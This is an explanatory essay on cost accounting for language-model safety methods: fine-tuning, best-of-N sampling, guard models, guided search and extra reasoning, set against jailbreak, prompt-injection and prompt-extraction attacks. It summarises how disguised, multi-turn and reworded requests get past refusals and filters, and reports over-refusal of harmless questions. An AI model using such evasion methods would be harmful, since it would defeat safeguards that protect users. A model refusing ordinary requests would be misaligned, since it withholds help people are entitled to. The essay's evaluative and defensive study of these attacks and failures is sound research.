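# Fair cost accounting when comparing training-time and inference-time safety methods

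## The two kinds of safety method and where their costs fall

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes a good deal of dangerous material, and without further work they will often repeat it to anyone who asks. Developers have two broad ways to prevent this. A training-time method changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before the public uses it. An inference-time method leaves the weights alone and acts while the model answers, for example by filtering requests or by generating several answers and choosing among them. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety Context Injection* and give the usual objections, that retraining is expensive to repeat when new attacks appear and that careful analysis of every request adds delay and extra tokens (the word fragments in which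 a model reads and writes).

Inference-time safety methods and fine-tuning use resources at different times. Research papers often report that an inference-time method is safer than fine-tuning or uses fewer resources, but that result can change depending on what the paper counts.

Suppose a company is about to release a chat model with eight billion parameters and wants it to decline dangerous requests. The company can fine-tune the model to refuse them. Or it can leave the model unchanged, sample eight answers to every request, and return the one that a second model, trained to recognise harmful text, scores as safest.

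### Changing the weights before release

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of chosen examples. To teach refusals, the company gathers harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and mixes these pairs with ordinary questions and answers so that the model keeps its general skills. The training software shows the model a request, measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the target answer, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a model replies safely to about 95% of toxic requests when refusals make up about 5% of the examples.

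Kim and Kim (2026) describe such a run in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained open models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, showing each example ten times. A 70-billion-parameter model had first rewritten the safety answers into a uniform format. After training on a stock refusal followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests. Its attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that obtain a harmful answer, averaged 21% on four tougher test collections, which include requests worded to get past refusals. The same model answered only about 40% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim dropped the stock refusal and trained on the explanations alone, that figure rose to 65% for the same amount of training.

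Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers instead of target answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fine-tunes the model on good answers. People or another model then judge which of two answers is better, and the developer trains a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, the chat model generates answers, and the software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety version, Safe RLHF, which trains one scorer for helpfulness and another for harm, and limits the expected harm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and, as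 *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it generates no new answers during training.

The cost of all this varies enormously. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's refusals through later fine-tuning, needs about 13 minutes on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, to produce safety data for one model, and the developer can reuse the data across tasks. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports about three days per model for a training process based on reinforcement learning on 7,000 samples. That process draws eight answers per prompt and uses a 78-billion-parameter reward model that runs on eight chips of its own. The developer must also pay for people to write and compare answers, and for runs that fail. It pays for all of this before release, regardless of how many requests the model later serves.

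### Choosing among answers at the moment of use

The company's other option is best-of-N sampling, with N set to eight. The server draws N answers from the unchanged model. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A verifier, meaning any model that scores or classifies requests or answers, then rates each one, and the server returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines this common technique with a learned reward model as the verifier. The company's verifier is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or harmful.

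Choosing answers by safety score alone would tend to favour bland refusals, so practical systems often use two verifiers, one for safety and one for reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a pipeline that discards every answer the safety model rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score, or nothing if none remain. They prove that drawing more answers can make this pipeline less safe. For example, if one draw in a hundred is a harmful answer that passes the filter and outscores every safe answer the model could give, the chance of returning such an answer is at least about 8% with eight draws, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. Drawing more answers therefore always takes more compute, but may make the system less safe.

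Guided search acts earlier, while the model is still generating the answer. At each step, the software takes the most likely next tokens, and a verifier scores the partial answer that each would produce. The software multiplies each score by a chosen weight, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and uses the totals to pick a token. Chittepu and colleagues considered the top 50 tokens at every step. Scoring them separately would take 50 verifier passes for each token of output. For one of their methods, they trained a verifier that scores all possible next tokens in a single pass.

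Some inference-time methods check the request or the model's activations instead of generating several answers. Xu and colleagues place a guard model in front of the chat model. The guard reads the request once and either blocks it or attaches a short risk report for the chat model to use. A variant that uses more compute, meant for long or disguised requests, runs an agent that calls several analysis tools before it decides. A probe uses less compute than either. It is a small classifier that reads the chat model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway, so it needs no second language model.

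Inference-time methods such as extra sampling, verifier checks and added prompt text cost the company money on every request, harmless or dangerous, for as long as the service runs. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes that training costs grow with model size and recur with each new model, while methods that act during generation save on training but often add computation to the answers.

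### Two rules for counting operations

Three days on sixteen chips and half a second per request do not convert into each other easily. Comparisons therefore often start from the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication; a TFLOP is a trillion of them. For a model with P parameters, two rules of thumb carry most of the arithmetic:

- reading or generating text takes about 2P FLOPs per token;
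- training takes about 6P FLOPs per token.

Both come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 2 represents one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that traces the error back through the layers. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives the count for a single layer: 2 operations per parameter to run the layer forwards, 2 to find how the error depends on its inputs, and 2 to find how the error depends on its weights.

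The rules are approximations. They leave out the computation a model does to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this omitted term equals the 2P term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. The omission matters for attacks that fill the prompt with hundreds of examples. Some large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts only the active parameters for these models.

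Reinforcement learning, by contrast, takes more compute than the 6P rule gives. *sGPO* (2026) counts 2P to generate each training token, 2P for a frozen copy of the model that checks for drift, and 6P for the update itself. The total is 10P, excluding any reward model, and the paper uses 12P as the practical figure. A comparison that counts 6P per token for preference training with reinforcement learning therefore understates its compute.

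### Fixed, per-request, marginal and average cost

Kim and Kim's settings can be used to roughly estimate the compute for the company's fine-tuning run. Ten passes over 1,280 examples, at their maximum length of 2,048 tokens, make about 26 million tokens. At 6P FLOP per token, where P is the model's eight billion parameters, the run takes at most 1.26 million TFLOP. The true figure is lower because most examples are shorter than the maximum. Kim and Kim's technique also freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which avoids much of the backward-pass computation. But the estimate leaves out data preparation and any earlier attempts.

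This is a fixed cost, which the company pays once, however many requests it serves. It pays a per-request cost every time. If a request and its answer have 500 tokens each, the fine-tuned model uses 16 TFLOP per request, the same as before fine-tuning. Under best-of-eight, the server processes the request once and generates eight answers, which takes 72 TFLOP. If a guard model with one billion parameters processes the request together with each answer, it adds 16 TFLOP, for a total of 88.

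Average cost is total compute divided by the number of requests. For best-of-eight, it is 88 TFLOP per request at any volume, assuming the guard model adds no upfront cost. For the fine-tuned model, it falls from 1,274 TFLOP per request over the first thousand requests to a little over 17 over the first million. The break-even volume, at which the two methods have the same total cost, lies between those two volumes. These figures don't measure how safe the answers are.

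Marginal cost is the cost of adding one more unit. One more request adds 16 TFLOP under fine-tuning and 88 under best-of-eight. A ninth answer to the same request adds 10 TFLOP, 8 to write it and 2 to check it. The unit can also be a whole safeguard, in which case the marginal cost depends on what the company already has. If the company has already trained a guard model for another product, reusing it adds nothing to the fixed costs. If it must build one from scratch, training the model is an added fixed cost. Two companies can therefore correctly report different marginal costs for the same safeguard.

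Decisions about model size also involve a split between fixed and recurring compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates a model's lifetime compute as 6P times the tokens it trains on plus 2P times the tokens it will process in use, where P is the number of parameters. It then looks for the model that reaches a given quality with the least compute. A developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. Like safety budgeting, this method has the awkward requirement that the developer estimate demand before training starts.

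### Mixed systems and a disputed claim

In practice, the same system can have both training-time and inference-time costs. A verifier is itself a trained model, and a fine-tuned chat model may still have filters around it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a model for safety and then draws ten answers from it for each request, reaching over 90% safe responses.

Chittepu and colleagues' method keeps the chat model frozen but still requires a lot of training. They present it as a way to avoid the expense of retraining, and at inference it is best-of-N with N equal to 20. But they first trained a reward model and a harm model, each on two A100 chips, and generated 40,000 answers to set the balance between the two scores. Safe RLHF also needs a reward model and a harm model. The inference-time method skips the last stage, adjusting the chat model's own weights, but it generates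 twenty answers per request for as long as the model is in service.

Best-of-N also came close to the fine-tuned methods in their tests on a three-billion-parameter Llama model but did not beat them; Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference-time method that did better than fine-tuning. It adds one fixed example of a refused request to the end of each prompt. Against attacks that work through long or multi-turn conversations, it cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.7% to 2.8%, while two fine-tuning methods cut it to 33.3% and 30.3%. The fine-tuning took 5.5 and 4.2 hours, and the extra example added about 0.05 seconds per request. But another inference-time method in the same experiments, which generates and ranks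 five candidate answers, added 7.5 seconds per request and left the average attack success rate at about 64%, far above either fine-tuned model.

The claim that inference-time methods beat fine-tuning holds for only some pairs of methods, even within one set of experiments. Hours of training and seconds of delay are not enough to compare costs. The comparison also depends on how many requests will follow, who trained the verifier, and how much effort went into tuning each method. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which costs are counted.

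## What published comparisons count and what they leave out

Papers that propose an inference-time safety method usually begin by saying that training is expensive, but few measure the expense. More often, the researchers compare their method's running time with that of other inference-time methods. The five papers discussed here are only a selection, so they don't show how common each omission is across the field.

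### Claims about the cost of training

Chittepu and colleagues propose a best-of-20 method called LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation) as a way to avoid retraining. It gives each candidate answer the score r − λc, where r is a reward model's estimate of helpfulness, c is a harm model's estimate of harm, and λ is the weight on harm. They used their 40,000 sample answers, twenty for each prompt, to find the smallest λ that kept average harm under a chosen limit. Raising λ never increases the expected harm, so the software can find this value by repeatedly halving the search range. For their Llama model, λ was 0.6, so one extra point of harm cancels 0.6 points of helpfulness.

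The LARA paper compares LARA with Safe RLHF and with SafeDPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that takes harm labels into account. The models were Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The only duration the paper reports is about two minutes, for repeating the search for λ 10,000 times on resampled data. For training, it gives only the number of chips, which was four A100s for Safe RLHF, two for SafeDPO, and two for each of LARA's two scorers. It doesn't report training hours, or the time or compute used per request.

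Even these chip counts raise doubts about the claimed saving. SafeDPO needed one training run on two chips, while LARA needed two such runs, one for each scorer, and also generates twenty answers to every request. On a three-billion-parameter model, generating twenty 500-token answers takes about 60 TFLOP, compared with 3 for a single answer, and both scorers must then read all twenty. Nobody can calculate the totals without knowing how long the training runs took, but LARA may well have used more compute than SafeDPO both before and after release. The comparison would be different for a developer who already had both scorers.

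The case for LARA is stronger when the developer expects to change the safety limit often. Chittepu and colleagues recalculated λ for eight limits, from lenient to strict, without retraining anything, whereas Safe RLHF would need a new run for each. But no value of λ could meet the strictest limit, because twenty draws from the unchanged model did not include safe enough answers. The harm model also needs retraining if the developer changes the definition of harm and not just the amount allowed. The developer also cannot save money later by drawing fewer answers, because a λ calibrated on twenty answers is too aggressive for a smaller number.

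In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) call RLHF costly and prone to overfitting, and offer InferenceGuard, a form of guided search, as an alternative. They do not measure the cost of RLHF, and every method they compare with InferenceGuard also acts at inference time.

Xu and colleagues, who developed Safety Context Injection, also object to the cost of retraining but give no figure for it. Their experiments don't include a model they fine-tuned for comparison, because they study a company that uses another firm's model over the internet and cannot change its weights. The cost of fine-tuning is irrelevant to that company. But a developer who could use either kind of method can't tell from these experiments which is cheaper.

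### How the judge affects the result

A cost comparison also needs a measure of the safety obtained, and the result can depend on the grader. Chittepu and colleagues graded answers to 1,024 test prompts with two seven-billion-parameter models from the Beaver project, an open research effort on safety training. One model scored helpfulness and the other scored harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate both qualities from 1 to 10.

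Safe RLHF came out ahead under both judges, but LARA's position depended on the judge. The Beaver models rated best-of-20 with the calibrated harm penalty as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but rated its answers as highly harmful when there was no penalty. GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-20 roughly level with SafeDPO, and its ratings were much the same whether the penalty was zero, 0.6 or 2.0.

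Chittepu and colleagues attribute the difference to how GPT-4o-mini rates answers. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests that it was giving something close to a single grade for quality. They therefore recommend the Beaver scores for judging the trade-off. That seems reasonable for testing whether the penalty works. However, they trained LARA's scorers on BeaverTails, a dataset from the same project as the Beaver judges, so the judges may share some of the scorers' mistakes. A developer who trusted GPT-4o-mini would conclude that training the harm model had almost no benefit.

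### Timing each answer

Ji and colleagues report the average time per answer for every method they tested. InferenceGuard builds an answer in blocks of 32 tokens, generating 128 possible continuations for each block. A cost model scores the harm in each continuation token by token, and these scores count against a safety budget of 10. InferenceGuard heavily penalises any continuation that has used up its budget, keeps the best quarter, and continues from those. If none qualifies, it tries once more, avoiding the tokens from the failed attempt. One version adds a critic, a network of 0.7 billion parameters that predicts from the chat model's internal state whether the finished answer will stay within budget.

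The tests used two seven-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. The best-of-N rows below use the same safety budget.

| Model and method | Safety rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no safeguard | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver, no safeguard | 75.9% | 1.2 |
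| Beaver, best-of-100 | 97.2% | 40 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard does well against other inference-time methods. On Alpaca it was much safer than best-of-500 and took half the time. But it took about 65 times as long as Alpaca without a safeguard and about 33 times as long as Beaver without one.

Ji and colleagues do not discuss how the two unguarded models compare. Beaver's safety rate was 46 points higher than Alpaca's, and Beaver took only a tenth of a second longer per answer. InferenceGuard raised Alpaca's rate by 62 points but added about 70 seconds per answer. Safety training therefore seems to have delivered three-quarters of that improvement with almost no added time per answer. The comparison is rough because Ji and colleagues used ready-made models and do not report the resources used to train Beaver. The highest safety rates came from combining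 both kinds of method.

The safety rates deserve some caution because the cost model that guides InferenceGuard's search also grades the final answers. An answer counts as safe if its total cost stays within the budget of 10, which is the same condition the search tries to meet. A harmful answer that the cost model fails to detect therefore passes both the search and the grading. Ji and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy for their problem is safe with probability one if its expected cost is finite. A search over 128 continuations only approximates that policy, and on Alpaca about 9% of answers still exceeded the budget.

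The time per answer leaves out the work of training the critic. Ji and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt in a training set of 37,400 samples, up to 187,000 answers in total, and trained the critic on them for fifty passes. At Alpaca's usual speed, generating the answers one at a time would take about 57 hours, although a server can shorten this by generating many at once. They report no training time for the critic. The critic added three points to the safety rate and six seconds to each answer on Alpaca, and 0.3 points and no measurable time on Beaver.

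Response time in seconds also doesn't reflect all of the computation. With 128 continuations per block, the server can generate more than 16,000 tokens to return an answer of at most 128 tokens, and twice that if every block needs a second attempt. The chips generate many continuations in parallel, so the user does not wait 128 times as long.

### Timing the training run

*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. Developers often fine-tune a general model for a specialist subject such as medicine or programming, which can weaken its refusals. Code-LLaMA3-8B, a coding model, gave unsafe answers to 80% of harmful questions, compared with 3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model.

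EnchTable transfers safety from one model to a specialist model by arithmetic on the weights. It starts with a safe model that has the same architecture as the specialist, and fine-tunes it on 1,000 harmful questions and answers to remove its safety training. Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives a "safety vector", which represents what the model lost. EnchTable then scales this vector to limit the damage to the specialist's other skills, and adds it to the specialist's weights. This belongs with the training-time methods because it changes the weights before use, although the paper calls it tuning-free because the specialist needs no further training.

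Wu and colleagues compared EnchTable with DPO on Code-LLaMA3-8B, using 20,000 preference examples and six passes. Full DPO took 18,112 seconds, or about five hours. A low-rank version, which trains only small added matrices, took 9,210 seconds, and EnchTable took 395. EnchTable was also the safest, giving unsafe answers to about 5% of harmful questions, compared with 26% for full DPO and 53% for the low-rank version.

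These times understate EnchTable's advantage in one respect, because the DPO runs used four H800 chips while the EnchTable prototype used one. Full DPO took about 20 chip-hours and EnchTable about 0.1.

Other omissions favour EnchTable. Wu and colleagues do not break down the 395 seconds, so the figure may cover only adding the safety vector, not the training that produced it. They argue that a developer can train the vector once and reuse it for other models of the same architecture. The time needed to find good settings is also missing. In one set of tests, the unsafe rate fell below that of Meta's chat model only when the main scaling factor was between 0.10 and 0.14. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference warned that such tuning could add a large overhead.

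The biggest omission is the cost of the safe model that supplies EnchTable's vector. When Wu and colleagues took the vector from a base model without safety training, the unsafe rate was 73%, compared with 3% in the matching test with a safe model. EnchTable therefore depends on safety training that someone else has paid for. A small developer who can download a safe model for free may reasonably exclude that cost, but a laboratory that has to make the first safe model cannot.

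Wu and colleagues also tested two inference-time methods on coding models but reported neither time nor compute for them. SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of cautious tokens during generation, left 50% of answers unsafe. Self-Reminder, which adds a fixed safety instruction to each request, left 28% unsafe. That is close to the 26% left by full DPO, which took five hours on four chips, and a short instruction should add very little computation per request.

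The two methods differed much more in usefulness. The original model averaged 67% on two coding tests, compared with 60% after full DPO and 43% with Self-Reminder. A developer who looked only at safety and cost would probably choose Self-Reminder and end up with a far worse coding assistant.

### Counting tokens

Xu and colleagues measure each request's resource use in tokens. Their guard model adds a safety report of about 28 tokens to the chat model's prompt. Their agent writes a longer report, which averaged about 303 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 186 with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. By this measure, the agent uses roughly seven to eleven times as much as the guard.

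The extra analysis made a large difference against some attacks. The DRA attack disguises a harmful request and leads the model to reconstruct it. On one set of prompts, DRA succeeded against the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking 98% of the time with no defence, 67% with the guard and 1% with the DeepSeek agent. The gain was smaller against an attack that builds up a story over several turns, which succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 69% with the guard and 54% with the DeepSeek agent.

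But the token count includes only the report that reaches the chat model. The guard has to read all of a 500-token request before it writes its 28 tokens. With four billion parameters, that reading takes about 4 TFLOP, which the count leaves out. The count probably leaves out even more for the agent, which can call its underlying model several times and may reread the request, along with the results from its tools, on each call. Xu and colleagues do not report how many steps the agent took, so the true ratio between agent and guard could be much higher than eleven.

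Xu and colleagues overstate how much compute the defences use because they don't count what blocked requests save. When the guard or the agent blocks a request, the chat model never runs, which saves all the compute an answer would have taken. This saving would be large during an attack and small in ordinary use, when most requests are harmless. They also ran no tests on harmless requests, so their results leave out the effects of false refusals. They recommend the guard for services that need fast responses, but they report no response times.

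### Reporting both sides

Of these five papers, only the one by Chen and colleagues gives times for both kinds of method. It reports hours of training for the fine-tuned alternatives and seconds added to each request for its own method, which puts an example of a refusal in each prompt. A developer can use figures like these to begin to estimate how many requests it would take for the added time to exceed the training time.

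Chittepu et al. and Wu et al. also ran both kinds of method side by side, so they could have reported similar figures. Both groups could have found the missing time per request by timing the answers during their existing tests. The table compares what each group reported.

| Paper | Did the tests include a fine-tuned alternative? | Training cost reported | Cost per request reported |
|---|---|---|---|
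| Chittepu and colleagues (LARA) | Yes | Number of chips, but no hours | Number of answers drawn, but no time or compute |
| Ji and colleagues (InferenceGuard) | Only as a second starting model | None for RLHF; size and settings of the critic, but no hours | Seconds per answer for every method |
| Wu and colleagues (EnchTable) | Yes | Seconds and number of chips | None |
| Xu and colleagues (Safety Context Injection) | No | None | Length of the safety report, but no time or total compute |
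| Chen and colleagues (added refusal example) | Yes | Hours for two fine-tuned alternatives | Seconds added to each request |

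## Comparing at equal safety and equal usefulness

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one inference-time method let through about 3% of attacks and another about 64%. Because the methods provided such different levels of protection, we can't judge which was the better choice by comparing only the seconds each added.

Environmental scientists handle this problem with life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal. They state the total per functional unit, a fixed amount of service that every product in the comparison must provide. For house paint, the unit might be one square metre of wall covered for ten years, so the total for a thin paint that needs two coats includes both coats. Researchers now use functional units for language models too, for example in *BIRDS* (2026), which estimates how running the models affects biodiversity.

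The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, measured the carbon emissions of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Their unit was one token that arrived fast enough and belonged to an answer above a set quality score. They divided all the carbon from a run by the number of tokens that qualified, so tokens in poor answers raised the emissions per unit. With a low quality threshold and light traffic, the 7-billion-parameter model emitted the least carbon per unit. With the highest threshold, it emitted more than 1.8 times as much per unit as the 32-billion-parameter model, because fewer of its answers qualified.

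A unit for comparing safety methods could be 10,000 requests served with an attack success rate of at most 5%, false refusals of at most 2%, and a loss of at most one point on a test of general ability. The company would also have to use the same judge for every method, since how LARA compared with SafeDPO depended on the judge. The cost of each unit should include a share of training and experimentation as well as the cost of answering requests, as *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) recommends for machine learning in general. If two methods meet these conditions, the company can choose the cheaper one.

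### The price of the next point of safety

Often one method is both safer and more expensive. Health economists have the same difficulty when a new drug works better than the old one but costs more. They calculate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost divided by the extra effect:

(cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (effect of B − effect of A)

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect, including cost, and better in at least one. A buyer can discard a dominated option without calculating a ratio or deciding how much safety is worth.

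In a hypothetical case, a company's model without a safeguard gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning cuts this to 6% and costs $1 per 10,000 requests, with the training cost spread over expected traffic. Using a filter instead cuts it to 4% but costs $3 per 10,000 requests, so neither option is better on both safety and cost.

The filter removes 16 points for $3, an average of about 19 cents per point. Fine-tuning removes 14 points for $1, or about 7 cents per point. Choosing the filter over fine-tuning means paying another $2 to remove two more points. Those two points cost $1 each, 14 times as much as each of the first 14, which can't be seen from the filter's average.

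The cost of preventing one harmful answer also depends on how many requests are harmful. It equals the extra cost divided by the product of the number of requests, the share of them that are harmful, and the reduction in the attack success rate. The table shows this cost for the same two options.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Fine-tuning: cost per harmful answer prevented | Filter instead of fine-tuning: cost per additional harmful answer prevented |
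|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 cents | 10 cents |
| 1% | 7 cents | $1 |
| 0.1% | 71 cents | $10 |
| 0.01% | $7.14 | $100 |

A public chatbot under constant attack might be near the top of this table, and an internal office assistant near the bottom. A price of $100 would be low for preventing an answer that helps someone build a weapon but high for preventing an insult. An attack success rate usually counts both equally, so a company needs separate figures for the harms it considers most serious.

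The effect in these calculations must be the change in the whole system. Counting the requests that a filter blocks overstates it, because the model would have refused some of them anyway. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text filter in front of two open models and sent them disguised harmful requests. The filter blocked 28 to 30% of the requests but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points. A company that counted blocks as the effect would underestimate the cost of each harmful answer prevented, in the worst case by a factor of three.

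### What extra reasoning buys

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. By letting them write more, a developer can increase inference compute gradually and see how much safety each increase brings. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without training the models against the attacks in the study.

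In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker had written to elicit a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model read a web page containing planted instructions. In some arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

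For harmful requests, more reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed collection of 35 known attacks. But an attacking model that reworded each request and learned from its failures usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model under attack reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacking model often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for information that also has legitimate uses. The grader could count the answer as a success for the attacker even when the answer broke none of OpenAI's policies. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't determine what the rule should be. A developer with that problem would do better to spend the money clarifying its policy.

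Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They then tried their successful attacks at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

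Finding a new attack took about seven more attempts at level 5 than at level 3. Reused attacks succeeded only two percentage points less often, a difference of fewer than two of the 80 prompts tested. Level 5 might be worth using if a service faces skilled attackers, but not if most of its attackers copy prompts from the internet. The testers found only 20 successful attacks per level, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

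Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise with 12 open models. They gave each model a reasoning budget between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The software made the model answer immediately if it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early.

Robustness here means the share of attacks that the model resisted. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document. The robustness of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to these attacks rose from about 35% to 75% between the smallest and largest budgets. Its robustness to attempts to extract confidential instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But the models gained little on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

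At 2P FLOPs per token, the extra 15,900 tokens take QwQ-32B about 1,000 TFLOP per request, or roughly 25 TFLOP for each point gained against prompt injection and 50 for each point gained against extraction. For harmful requests, each point takes so much compute that the extra tokens are almost entirely wasted as a safety measure. However, longer reasoning also tends to improve answers to ordinary questions, so a company that would have used it anyway shouldn't attribute all of the extra compute to safety.

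Extra reasoning can also do harm if attackers can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained the material that the attacker wanted. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. They attribute this to each extra token being another chance to produce something harmful. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 10,000, that lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Whether a harmful token matters depends on the attack. A password leaked in the reasoning is a loss, but an injected instruction that the model mentions and doesn't carry out may be harmless.

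### An earlier disappointment with image classifiers

Researchers had already tried using inference compute to make image classifiers more robust. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The main training-time defense, adversarial training, includes altered images in the training data. Around 2020, several groups proposed defenses that act at test time instead, by cleaning up each image or adjusting the model before it gives a label.

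Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Standard attacks often fail against a defense that changes its behaviour for each image, so the researchers designed attacks for each defense. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported. Accuracy on attacked images fell from a reported 79.2% to 66.6% for one defense, and from 69.7% to 33.7% for another.

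They also tested the same classifiers without the defenses. In four cases, the classifier was more accurate on attacked images without the defense. In a fifth, it scored 66.6% either way, but took eight times as long with the defense. So in five of the nine cases, the plain classifier did at least as well as the defended version on both robustness and running time. Going by its developers' figure, the fifth defense would have improved accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points, which might well have justified the extra time.

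The other four defenses did add some robustness. The largest gain, from zero to 33.7%, took 176 times the inference time. But the adversarially trained classifiers in the same study reached between about 49% and 67% with no added inference time. That comparison favours training, because it leaves out the considerable compute that adversarial training needs. Even so, the defense that multiplies inference time by 176 would use less compute overall only if a user processed very few images.

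Later work suggests that inference compute is more useful after training has made a model somewhat robust. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. They increased inference compute by repeating a defensive instruction up to five times in the prompt. This raised the average number of optimisation steps a strong attack needed from 25 to 63 for the version with the most adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 for the version with none.

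The cost-effectiveness of an inference-time method can depend on the model's earlier training. If a company tests extra reasoning on a model without safety training, it may reject a method that would have worked well on a trained one. Testing a filter on the same model may overstate its benefit, because a trained model that refuses most harmful requests leaves fewer harmful answers for the filter to block. The company should measure each addition on the system it will use.

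### Capability lost in safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with first studying it in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

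The loss can matter much more than the compute. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B separately on two datasets of 1,000 safety examples, showing it each example five times. In the first dataset, every answer was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The second was a sample from SafeChain, whose answers contain long reasoning about safety.

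| Training data | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Training time on eight H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 63.4% | None |
| SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% | 15 minutes |
| Short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% | 10 minutes |

Short refusals made the model safer than SafeChain did, and in less training time, but they also halved its accuracy. They therefore dominate SafeChain only if the comparison leaves out accuracy. The incremental ratio can show this if lost accuracy replaces money. With SafeChain, the model lost about 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of harmful answers removed. Moving from SafeChain to short refusals lost about 0.8 points for each further point removed.

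Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, and it became worse on both safety and usefulness. Its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, and its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 49.5% to 41.4%.

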